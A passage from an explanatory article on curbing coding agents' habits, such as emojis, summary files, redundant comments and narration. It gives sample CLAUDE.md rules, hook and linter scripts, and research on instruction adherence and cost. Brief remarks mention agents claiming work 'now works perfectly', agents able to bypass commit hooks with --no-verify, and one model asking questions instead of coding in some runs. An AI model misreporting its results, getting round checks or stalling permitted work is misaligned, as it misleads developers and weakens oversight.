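Developers can describe the output they want, which gives the model an alternative to the unwanted habit. For example, "Report finished work in the chat" gives the model a place for a report it might write anyway. Such instructions can be too vague, however. Claude Code's newer instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code works only if that code is worth imitating. If an earlier agent commented every line of a file, the next agent would do the same.

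The pointer comes from *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files*, which calls the problem "100% solvable" this way but gives no measurements. Under the linked guide, SimpleDoc, new documents go in `docs/`, have lowercase names that begin with the date, and name their author at the top. General files such as README.md are exempt. These details are in a separate file so that the agent doesn't have to load them in every session. The pointer fails if the agent doesn't open the guide or doesn't treat its summary as documentation. Even when the agent follows the guide, it may still write a useless report and simply give it a tidier name and location.

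Two pieces of Anthropic's advice on wording instructions seem to conflict. In its CLAUDE.md documentation, it recommends instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly". But in its guide to Fable 5, it says that a short instruction to be brief works as well as listing each unwanted pattern, such as comments that describe the next line.

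The sample instruction in that guide, about 90 words long, covers the final message and what to leave out, but not comments. If it reduces comments too, the model must be applying a general preference for brevity to the code. Anthropic published no figures for this, and the claim is about Fable 5, so a team using Fable 5.2 or another vendor's model would have to test it.

A general instruction to be brief can cover many forms of excess, since brevity is a matter of degree. But whether a log may contain a tick is a yes-or-no question, and a short, well-chosen message can still include one, so a project that needs plain logs should say so explicitly.

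Anthropic also suggests adding emphasis such as "IMPORTANT" to a rule the model tends to miss, and deleting any line that can be removed without causing mistakes. It recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because the model follows instructions in longer files less reliably. Adding a separate rule for every emoji, heading and cheerful phrase could therefore make the model less likely to follow more important rules.

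### A file for the date-parser project

Suppose the team in the invented example uses Claude Code, and the program it reads its logs in garbles emojis and check marks. This CLAUDE.md would cover the project:

```markdown
<!-- Owner: Priya. Review when we replace the log viewer or JavaScript's Date. -->
- Run `npm test` before you commit, and report the result.
- `Date` counts months from 0. Our own functions count them from 1.
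- In code, logs and commit messages, write OK or ERROR instead of emojis or check marks, because our log viewer garbles them.
- Use comments to explain why the code is needed, not what it does.
- In commit messages, put what changed on the first line and the reason below it.
- Report finished work in the chat, not in a new file.
- Keep notes on unfinished work in `notes/`, which Git ignores, and delete them when the work is done.
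- Before creating or editing a file in `docs/`, read `docs/HOW_TO_DOC.md`.
```

Each line has a purpose:

1. The comment tells maintainers who decides about the file and when a rule may be out of date. Claude Code removes such comments before loading CLAUDE.md, so this one uses no context. An agent that opens the file to prune it does see the comment.
2. A test result gives the agent something true to report in place of "now works perfectly".
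3. This fact would have prevented the original bug. It also tells a later agent why the subtraction is there.
4. The reason extends the rule to symbols it doesn't name, and the replacement words are easy to search for.
5. This keeps comments that give reasons, which a flat ban would remove.
6. This puts the cause of the bug where a maintainer will look for it.
7. This prevents FIX_SUMMARY.md and gives the report another destination. It doesn't mention Markdown, so switching to .txt isn't a way round it.
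8. Without this line, the previous one might discourage notes that a long task needs.
9. The project's real documentation has rules of its own, which the agent needs only when it works there.

A tenth line belongs in the developer's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`: "Start your final message with the outcome, and leave out anything that wouldn't change what I do next." Only that developer reads the chat, and a colleague may prefer more detail.

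Without the comment, the project file is about 110 words. The median for the popular projects in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* is 818 words, though most of those projects have more to explain. The team should also set `includeGitInstructions` to false to turn off Claude Code's built-in commit and pull request instructions, which could conflict with line 6.

### What a program can detect

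| Habit | A program can detect | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Particular characters in a file or commit message | Whether an emoji is there for a reason |
| Summary files | A new Markdown file in the wrong folder | Whether anyone needs the document |
| Comments | Certain phrases, or a high proportion of comments | Whether a comment adds anything to the code |
| Narration | The length of a message | Whether it contains a finding |

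The easiest checks look for a character or a file path. They run either in the harness while the agent works or in Git when someone makes a commit.

### Blocking new Markdown files

Claude Code can run a script before each tool call, using what Anthropic calls a PreToolUse hook. This script, saved as `.claude/hooks/new-markdown.cjs`, blocks new Markdown files in the project unless they are in `docs/` or `notes/`:

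```javascript
const fs = require("fs");
const path = require("path");

const { tool_input } = JSON.parse(fs.readFileSync(0, "utf8"));
const target = tool_input.file_path;
const file = path.relative(process.env.CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR, target);
const permitted = /^(docs|notes|\.\.)[\\/]/.test(file);

if (file.endsWith(".md") && !fs.existsSync(target) && !permitted) {
  console.error("Put new Markdown files in docs/ or notes/. " +
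                "Report finished work in the chat.");
  process.exit(2);
}
```

The team registers the script in `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "node \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/new-markdown.cjs\""
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

If the agent tries to write FIX_SUMMARY.md, the following happens:

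1. Before writing anything, Claude Code passes the tool call to the script.
2. The script works out where the file would go and whether it already exists.
3. It prints an explanation and exits with code 2, which blocks the call.
4. Claude Code passes the explanation to the model, which can put the report in the chat instead.

The `\.\.` in the pattern permits files outside the project. Without it, the hook would also block the Markdown notes that Claude Code's memory feature keeps in the developer's home folder.

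The hook can still block a file the user asked for, such as a README.md for a new package. It can also miss a file that an agent creates with a shell command, because it only checks the Write tool, or one with a different extension, such as FIX_SUMMARY.txt. A team can run a similar check on newly added files at commit time, which works however the agent created them, but by then the files are already on the developer's disk.

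If the script crashes, it exits with a different code, and Claude Code writes the file anyway. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option that makes a failed hook block the action, but only for hooks that developers register through its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other products on Claude Code. A team should therefore test the hook by asking the agent for a forbidden file and repeat the test after changing the script.

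### Rejecting emojis in commit messages

Git can run a script called `commit-msg` on every commit message, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the script exits with an error, Git doesn't make the commit.

```javascript
#!/usr/bin/env node
const message = require("fs").readFileSync(process.argv[2], "utf8");

if (/\p{RGI_Emoji}|[✓✔✗✘]/v.test(message)) {
  console.error("Remove the emoji or check mark from the commit message.");
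  process.exit(1);
}
```

JavaScript's simpler pattern, `\p{Emoji}`, also matches digits and the # sign, because Unicode uses them to build keycap emojis. A check that used it would reject "Fix #12". `RGI_Emoji` matches only complete emojis, so the script has to list plain check marks and crosses separately.

Even this version can wrongly reject a commit. With `git commit -v`, Git adds the diff to the text that the developer edits, and the script reads that text before Git removes the diff. If a developer deleted a rocket emoji from a source file, the script would reject the commit because the deleted emoji still appears in the diff.

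The check also has gaps. Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, so each developer has to switch them on, and anyone, including an agent, can skip them with `--no-verify`. When GitHub combines a pull request into one commit, it does so on its own servers, where the local script doesn't run. Repeating the check on the pull request's title and description covers that case. The check is unsuitable for projects that use gitmoji.

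### Checking source files

A linter is a program that checks source code against a set of rules. This configuration for ESLint, a common linter for JavaScript, covers two of the patterns in the example:

```javascript
// eslint.config.mjs
export default [{
  rules: {
    "no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
      selector: "CallExpression[callee.object.name='console'] " +
                "Literal[value=/[✓✗\\p{Extended_Pictographic}]/u]",
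      message: "Write OK or ERROR instead of a symbol."
    }],
    "no-warning-comments": ["error", { terms: ["now fixed"] }]
  }
}];
```

The first rule checks for symbols in text passed to `console.log` and similar functions, so it flags "✅ Date parsed successfully!" but ignores emojis elsewhere in the program. It misses text in backticks, which JavaScript programmers use to insert values into a message, unless the team adds a second selector. It also rejects a copyright sign, because Unicode puts it in the same group as pictures.

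The second rule flags comments that begin with "now fixed", such as "Now fixed to handle months correctly". It would also flag "Now fixed by law at 20%", which may usefully explain a tax rate. Each phrase added to the rule catches more comments about past edits, but also more legitimate comments.

Claude Code can run the linter after each edit using a hook, which Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write. The agent then sees the error and can correct it before committing. But the quickest fix is to delete the tick emoji, which still leaves a premature success message in the log.

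### Removing the agent's credit line

To remove Claude Code's co-author line and the robot-emoji line in its pull request descriptions, VelvetShark's *TIL*, updated in November 2026, recommends setting `attribution` to `false`. That short form needs version 2.1.281 or later. Older versions accept this longer one:

```json
{
  "attribution": { "commit": "", "pr": "", "sessionUrl": false }
}
```

The last entry removes the session link that Claude Code adds to some commits and pull requests, such as those made in cloud sessions.

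The longer form is safer in a team's shared settings file because older versions of Claude Code reject the short form. According to VelvetShark, they then ignore the whole file, including the hook that blocks summary files. Anthropic says the developer sees an error at the start of an interactive session. In an unattended run, Claude Code continues without the file and shows no error.

Much of the online advice predates these settings. Claude Directory's *Remove Co-Authored-By from Commits* still recommends the `includeCoAuthoredBy` key, which DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* describes as deprecated. For Codex, *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* explained in March 2026 that an empty `commit_attribution` value removes the credit line. Developers can set this separately for different kinds of work, for example keeping the credit line in automated runs and dropping it elsewhere.

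Claude Code combines instructions, but when two settings files give different values for `attribution`, it uses the value from the more specific file. A project's shared file therefore overrides a developer's general preference. The developer can override the shared file with `.claude/settings.local.json`, so a project that requires the credit line can't enforce it through its shared file.

A developer should check the project's rules before removing the line that credits the AI. More projects forbid AI credits in commit messages than require them, but the reverse is true for pull requests. Among files with rules for pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure of AI use or credit for the agent, and 1.9% prohibit it.

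### Putting notes somewhere else

A team can also accept that agents write notes and keep them out of the repository. uma-chan (2026), in *Stop AI from Scattering Docs*, presents a script of about 100 lines called mkmd, which creates an empty Markdown file in the developer's home folder and prints its path. For the date-parser project, the agent might run this:

```text
mkmd --dir research --label date-bug
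```

The result would be a file such as this one, where the last six letters are random so that two notes never get the same name:

```text
~/.local/state/mkmd/acme-dates/2026-12-05-main/research/date-bug-aB3xKq.md
```

The path contains the repository, the date and the branch (the line of development the agent is working on), so a developer can easily find a day's notes and delete them together. The instruction file needs one line telling the agent to create working files with mkmd, and uma-chan adds a short table of suggested folders and labels. uma-chan reports that the agent works out the rest from the script's help text.

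mkmd depends on the agent choosing to use it, so it works best alongside a hook that blocks the alternative. The two can also get in each other's way, and uma-chan's own setup needs an exception for the mkmd folder. A newer Claude Code setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, causes a similar problem. With it switched on, the agent could create the note with a shell command and then find that the Write tool refuses to fill it. Pointing mkmd at a folder inside the project that Git ignores should avoid this.

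Notes in a home folder are also invisible to colleagues and to agents on other machines, so they're a poor place to record a decision the team will need next year.

### What still needs judgement

A linter can't distinguish a comment that repeats the code, such as "Subtract 1 from the month", from one that explains it, such as "Date counts months from 0". Both are short comments above the same line, so a limit on the proportion of comments might remove the useful one. Telling them apart requires knowing what a JavaScript programmer can already see in the code.

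Anthropic suggests having a fresh agent review a change, seeing only the change and the criteria for judging it. A team could ask this agent to list comments that merely repeat the code beside them. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find problems will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the developer should treat the list as suggestions, especially when a comment gives a reason the reviewer doesn't recognise.

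Narration is the hardest of these habits to check automatically, because the user may already have read a message before a script can measure it. Claude Code can run a script when the agent tries to end its turn, and the script can make the agent continue. But if the script rejected a final message for being too long, the agent would write another, and the user would have two to read.

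## Do the instructions work, and what do they cost?

Agents follow instructions more often than not, but they consistently ignore some of them. The text of a rule adds almost no overhead, but obeying it takes the agent extra work and sometimes makes the code worse. A small test is unlikely to reveal that drop in code quality.

### Does the layout of the file matter?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, varied four features of an instruction file and used a script to count how often Claude Code followed one rule in it. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the models wrote that comment in none of 1,669 functions, so any that appeared with the rule were a response to it.

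The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 runs for each version of the file.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
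| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. The data favour no effect for length and contradiction, but for position and number of files they only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points. The results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep the file under 200 lines, though McMillan tested only one very simple rule and no file longer than 500 lines.

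The task mattered much more than the file.

| Task | Functions per run | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Restructure an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would include the comment fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance would drop to about 69% by the eleventh function and 56% by the twenty-first. The actual decline was less regular, with no overall decline in the login task but a drop from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth in the dashboard's component files. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it,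 so it needs confirming.

An agent may therefore follow a rule about comments in a two-line fix but stop following it halfway through a large feature. McMillan suggests backing up such rules with hooks and linters, which work the same way however long the session runs.

More capable models did not always follow the instruction more often. With the same file, Opus 4.6 included the comment in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different thinking settings. It also asked a question instead of writing code in 18 of its 100 runs with an instruction file.

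### Does the wording matter?

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, kept the rule and changed its wording. They added a Python version of McMillan's rule to the end of real projects' instruction files and ran 86 tasks three times with each of four wordings:

- **Direct:** add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- **With a reason:** the same sentence, plus an explanation that an audit system uses the marker.
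- **Conditional:** if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibitive:** never add or modify a function without the comment.

A run counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
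| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Conditional wording did worse than a direct instruction for every model in the table, and reliably so for the first three. Giving a reason for the rule made no difference to Opus 5, helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5. This is some evidence against the advice to explain every rule, but the experiment only covered cases that the rule spelled out, and a reason is most likely to help in cases that the rule doesn't mention.

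The result for the prohibitive style is weak evidence about rules like "never use emojis". Tsuchida and colleagues tested a demand for a comment, phrased as a ban. The agent obeys it by adding a comment, whereas it obeys an emoji ban by leaving something out. The study also tested only one sentence per style, so a poor result could come from clumsy wording rather than the style itself.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of 12 models on 256 rules, found no such weakness in bans. The models broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or a minimum amount, and 20.8% of those that forbade an action or set a maximum.

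### Rules that go against a model's habits

An agent can seem to obey a rule when it would have behaved that way anyway. To account for this, Huang and colleagues identified which rules opposed what models do without instructions, partly by running tasks with the rule left out. All 12 models scored lower on those rules than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

Rules against chat-style artefacts nearly always belong in that group, because people ban emojis only after an agent has used them. The models also scored lowest, at 70.9%, on a category called output control, which would probably include most limits on narration. These percentages are approximate because a language model made most of the judgements, and a different judge agreed with it only 62.1% of the time.

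An agent can follow each rule most of the time and still often fail to follow the whole file. In *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an older generation of models, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of individual checks but satisfied every check in only 28.1% of tasks. Each task had about 33 checks. Short files have the same problem to a lesser degree. If an agent followed each of the eight rules for the date-parser project 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all eight in 0.86⁸, or about 30%, of the sessions where they all applied.

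Evidence from real projects is less precise but supports the same conclusion. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against commits that agents made while those instructions were in force. Average compliance per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. The compliance rate for instructions about documentation was 60.2%.

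Some of that split arises because half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, but it remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five. A bigger problem is that only 71.3% of the scripts in a sample they checked by hand tested the instruction correctly. The commits also come from the same 2025 dataset as the emoji scores, so they don't show how current models behave either. Still, a team that sees an agent break a rule in several commits in a row should probably replace or enforce the rule instead of waiting for the agent to follow it.

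### What a whole instruction file costs

Agents do extra work to follow instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less well-known ones. Only the less well-known projects had instruction files written by their developers. The agents also used their own setup commands to generate files for both sets.

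| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Machine-written | 138 from less well-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written | The same 138 | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically reliable, but developer-written files did reliably better than machine-written ones. Developer-written files raised costs by an average of 19% across the four agents, according to the paper's cost table, although the paper describes 19% as the largest increase. The increase ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2, whose costs varied a lot between tasks.

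Earlier versions of the study sounded more negative. *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (Osmani, February 2026) reported that machine-written files reduced success by 2–3% and developer-written ones raised it by about 4%. In a conference abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The latest version reports only that the files don't generally improve success, which is weak evidence that they make agents worse.

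The agents cost more to run because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools named in the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with a developer-written file.

Osmani describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which Lulla and colleagues ran an agent on 124 pull requests. When an AGENTS.md file was present, the median run took 28.64% less time and produced 16.58% fewer output tokens. The researchers did not measure whether the code was correct. Osmani suggests that their files contained useful knowledge written by people, but developer-written files also raised costs in the ETH Zurich study. The different measures may explain part of the difference,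 because a few very expensive runs can raise an average without changing the median, and output tokens account for only part of the cost.

These figures apply to whole files, most of which have nothing to do with emojis or summaries. A rule such as "run `npm test` before you commit" adds a step to every task, but "write OK instead of a check mark" doesn't. The eight rules for the date-parser project total about 160 tokens, which cost about 0.4 cents over a session of 100 requests at Opus 5.5's prices. A rule against summary files could save money if it stops the agent from writing them.

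The study also measured success only by tests, so a file that made the agents' code, comments and commit messages much easier to read would have scored no better than one that didn't.

### The 25-word limit

The clearest public case of a style rule damaging the work comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems but also used more output tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and the final message to 100 words unless the task required more.

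Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no regression in its chosen evaluations. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026.

Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since early March. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20, after four days.

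The limits can't explain most of the complaints, which began six weeks before the limits were introduced. Anthropic traced the earlier complaints to a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that deleted the model's past reasoning, and had fixed both by April 10.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic did not describe the evaluation or give a margin of error, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the limits hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same instruction might be harmless in another harness. Because one instruction set both limits, the result doesn't show whether the drop came from shorter narration, shorter final messages or both.

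### Why might less narration make the code worse?

Anthropic did not explain the drop, so what follows is conjecture.

The text between tool calls may serve as working notes. If the model writes "`Date` counts months from 0, and two other functions make the same mistake", that sentence stays in the conversation and can guide an edit twenty steps later. Under a 25-word limit, the model might leave out the second half and then fail to fix the other functions. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that banning comments made some models solve fewer problems.

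The bug that deleted past reasoning offers some indirect support. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code kept discarding all but the latest block of reasoning. The model continued working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. Losing the record of why it had done something evidently made its work worse. However, the word limits didn't remove the model's separate reasoning, and a model that can write notes there should need narration less.

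The model may also have planned less, checked less or stopped sooner because it applied the limits too widely, even though they mentioned only visible text. Or keeping to an exact number of words may have given it one more thing to get right at every step.

If the model uses its narration as notes, a word limit should do the most harm on long tasks and when the model's separate reasoning is turned off. If the model applies the limit too broadly, its reasoning should also get shorter, and it should run fewer tests. Anthropic could check both explanations against its own records.

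A shorter final message is a less likely cause, because in an automatic evaluation the model normally writes that message after its last edit, when the code can no longer change.

### Anthropic deletes most of its prompt

Three months later, Anthropic announced it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The removed rules included "default to writing no comments", a limit of one short line per comment, and the ban on planning documents the user hadn't requested.

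Anthropic knew these rules were sometimes wrong, since some users want documentation and some complex code needs a comment of several lines. It accepted those mistakes because, without the rules, older models often wrote incorrect comments. It now relies on newer models to use judgment and to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

Older models still get the full prompt. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that each model now has its own system prompt and that only the most advanced ones get the short version. A developer who uses the short prompt with a cheaper model may therefore bring back the old behaviour.

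"No measurable loss" deserves some caution, because Anthropic had also measured no loss before it released the word limits. But it later promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the prompt, so the July tests were probably more thorough. Anthropic also left out the most relevant figures, which are how many comments and planning documents the newer models write without the old rules. We therefore know that the code still works, but not whether it has become more cluttered.

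OpenAI gives similar advice with more numbers. Willison quotes its guide to GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. The advice covers repeated instructions, examples and long tool descriptions, so we can't infer from these gains what removing a style rule would do.

### Conflicting instructions and lists of bans

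Anthropic made the deletions partly because instructions from different places contradicted each other. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicting instructions came from the system prompt, the user and skills (sets of instructions that Claude Code loads for particular jobs). Anthropic says the model can usually work out what the user wants, but has to think harder to do so.

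McMillan's experiment included a conflict of this kind. CLAUDE.md required the `// @tracked` comment inside each function, while AGENTS.md included the instruction "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies." The agent wrote the required comment as often with the ban as without it. McMillan's test measured only whether that comment appeared, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic. The agent may have reasoned longer because of the conflict, and it may have dropped other comments to comply with the ban.

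Developers also can't assume that models will follow the latest instruction. Huang and colleagues gave nine older models pairs of contradictory rules, with each rule in a different place. On average, the models gave equal priority to the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message, and less to descriptions of tools and skills. This result is rough, because the study used only four pairs of rules and the models differed. But if CLAUDE.md bans comments, a user who types "document this function" may not get any, so changing the file is safer.

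Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar told Willison that "do not do this" instructions influence Claude very strongly and become extremely confusing when they conflict with a later user request. The team therefore gives newer models more context and fewer hard constraints. Wu added that a system prompt instruction applies to every request, so one that is right 90% of the time will still be applied in the 10% of cases where it is wrong. Wu recommends looking for those cases and softening the wording until the instruction is always true.

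The public evidence that lists of bans harm newer models is mostly this testimony. The people who gave it run many evaluations, but they haven't published a comparison of the same rules written as bans and as descriptions of the wanted output. The 80% cut removed examples and repetition as well as bans, so we can't tell how much each removal contributed.

The argument is also stronger for some bans than for others. "Never write comments" is wrong whenever the code needs explaining, but "No emojis in log messages" has few exceptions in a project whose log viewer garbles them, so it is unlikely to conflict with a user's request.

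### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Anthropic names three ways to make a model less wordy: training, prompting, and changing how the product displays the model's thinking. It used all three for Opus 4.7.

According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". OpenAI says the extra training data emphasised "human-like coding style". It had trained the previous Codex model, codex-1, in the same way.

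OpenAI did not report how this affected comments. In Kraishan's comparison of mid-2025 pull requests, Codex commented about as little as people did. OpenAI's training is a plausible reason, but Devin commented just as little.

More recently, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 directly on coding style and communication. Anthropic's shorter prompt may also reflect training. If Opus 5 matches the surrounding code without detailed rules, its training has probably made those rules unnecessary.

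| | Prompting | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Vendors and developers | Vendors, or anyone able to train an open model |
| Time to undo a mistake | Days, or minutes for a developer's own file | Often until the next model |
| Variation between projects | Each project can have its own rules | One default for everyone |
| Cost in use | Tokens and attention in every session | None per session |
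| Reliability | Lower when a rule opposes the model's habits | Changes the habit itself |

Vendors sometimes use a prompt because it is too late to change the training, as OpenAI did when it told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins in Codex. Training can also create new habits by accident, which is how the mentions of goblins began. No vendor can train a model to suit both a project that uses gitmoji and one that bans emojis, so some rules will always have to come from the project.

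### How to test one rule

A team can find out fairly cheaply whether a rule works. Suppose it wants to test the line that tells agents to write OK or ERROR instead of emojis and check marks. The following procedure borrows from McMillan's:

1. **Define a violation.** Write a script that searches the agent's changes, including commit messages, for emojis and check marks. Count any that the task requires separately.
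2. **Choose the tasks.** Take about 30 past changes that have tests. Include some long ones, because compliance may fall during a session, and a few where the rule could get in the way, such as adding a tick to a web page.
3. **Fix everything else.** Use the same model, effort setting and version of the harness throughout.
4. **Run each task with and without the rule.** Reset the repository before each run, and alternate between the two versions in case the service changes during the test.
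5. **Record three things:** the violations, whether the tests passed, and the tokens used.
6. **Read some of the output.** The agent may have replaced a tick with "SUCCESS!!!", which the script would miss.

To check a rule against summary files, the script should look for any new file the task didn't need, whatever its extension. To check a rule about comments, a person or another model has to judge a sample without knowing which version produced it.

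The results for the emoji rule might look like this invented example:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an emoji or check mark | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Average cost per run | $1.20 | $1.22 |

The rule clearly reduces emojis, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as 12 to 3. Its effect on test results is much less clear. One fewer run passed with the rule, a drop of 3 points, but with so few runs the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the rule could be raising the pass rate or seriously lowering it.

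A standard formula gives the number of runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, *p* and *q*:

runs = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The team needs 29 runs of each version to detect a fall in emojis from 40% of runs to 10%, and about 2,900 of each to detect a fall in test success from 80% to 77%. At $1.20 per run, the emoji test costs about $70 and the success test about $7,000. This suggests how Anthropic could test its word limits for weeks without noticing a drop of about three percentage points.

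The formula assumes that every run is independent. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so 30 different tasks are more informative than three tasks run ten times each. Comparing the two versions task by task reduces the number of runs needed, though usually not enough for a small team to detect a 3-point effect.

Most teams will therefore have to settle for evidence that a rule works and does no obvious damage. That is probably enough for a rule that only affects log symbols, because it is unlikely to change the code's logic. A limit on comments or narration deserves a larger test, since it may remove text that the model uses while it works.

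When the team changes models, it can start with the runs without the rule. If 30 of them contain no emojis, the true rate is probably below 10%, and the team can delete the rule unless a single emoji would do real damage. In that case, a commit hook or a linter is a better safeguard than the rule.
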